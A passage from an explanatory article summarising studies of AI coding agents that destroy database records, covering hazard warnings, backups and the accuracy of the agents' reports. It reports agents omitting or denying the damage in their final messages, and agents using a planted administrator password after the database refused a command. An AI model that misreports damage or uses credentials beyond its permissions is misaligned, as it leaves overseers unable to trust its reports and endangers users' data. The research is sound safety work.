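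| A note stating the hazard but not its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| A note stating the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 sessions to 62% |

The most effective note to the agent would be something like "the tests drop the production database." Repeating "don't change anything" helps much less, probably because the agent doesn't count a test run as a change.

Wang and colleagues didn't count the agents' own accounts as evidence of harm, but they compared some of them with what had happened. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, or about 57%. GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, did so in 18 of 49, or about 37%. The researchers give no figures for the other three models and don't separate omissions from denials.

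Many of these messages may have been honest mistakes. Wang and colleagues had another model read 164 harmful sessions by Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent didn't name the hazard in any of them, although in 64 it had read something that revealed the hazard before it acted. An agent that runs the tests, sees them pass and reports that the search now works may not know that the production records are gone. By the grades used for the July incidents, it could check the truth but wouldn't necessarily have it in its context window.

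### Mistakes in databases

Kaya and colleagues point out that in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents, the data survived in a layer that the agent couldn't reach. The September deletion was the opposite case, because the agent could reach the project's Git history and there was no remote copy. Their study, published in November, tests how much a protected layer matters when an agent makes a mistake inside a database. They develop a database tool themselves, and they registered their hypotheses in advance.

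They first used a script to make 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table, on four common databases. Without preparation, almost every mistake that destroyed protected records did so permanently. They recovered every protected record when they had set up the minimum backup that each database's documentation recommends.

In 9,468 trials across nine databases, they then gave small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ordinary tasks with a hidden hazard. With standard settings, protected records were permanently lost in about 15% of the main trials on MySQL and SQLite, and in none of 432 on Cassandra. By default, Cassandra takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, so the agents' mistakes there were mostly reversible.

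Two other results resemble the PocketOS case. In more than half of the trials with permanent loss, the agent had destroyed only a backup copy stored next to the original. Sometimes it was literally following a request to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the list left out the backup. Kaya and colleagues also planted an administrator's password in a table and restricted the agents' permissions. The agents came across the password in 106 of the main trials and used it in 24, mostly after the database had refused a command. In an additional trial, an agent that had used such a password said so plainly in its report, unlike Crane's agent in its confession.

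Of the three projects, this one tests the agents' accounts most directly. Each agent had a tool for submitting a final report, and a program compared the report with the changes in the database. In 739 of the main trials the agent did some damage:

| Outcome | Damaging trials |
|---|---|
| No report, almost always because the agent ran out of turns | 123 |
| A report that missed or denied the change | At least 26 |
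| Other reports | At most 590 |

The program flagged 49 of the 616 written reports, but Kaya and colleagues read those 49 and found that 23 were accurate, which left 26. They didn't reread the reports that had passed, and the program passed any report that named a changed object, so some of the other 590 may still be misleading. At least a fifth of the damaging trials ended without a usable account, mostly because the agent never gave one. In automated tasks that nobody is watching, missing reports may be more common than false statements like those in the 2025 incidents.

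Only about 4% of the written reports were demonstrably wrong, far below the 37% and 57% that Wang and colleagues found, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the models, tasks and scoring all differ. One likely reason for the gap is the kind of damage. An agent that drops a table has the table's name in its own command and can easily repeat it in a report, while one that wipes a table by running a test program may never see the name. If that explains the gap, agents are much better at reporting what they did than side effects they didn't notice.

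The false location that Gemini CLI gave Gupta was probably an unnoticed side effect of this kind, unlike the false test reports to Lemkin.

Kaya and colleagues advise users to compare the database before and after to decide what to restore, rather than rely on the agent's report. In the Replit replication, that comparison would show 1,206 executives missing from the database, even if the agent had truthfully reported that every test passed.
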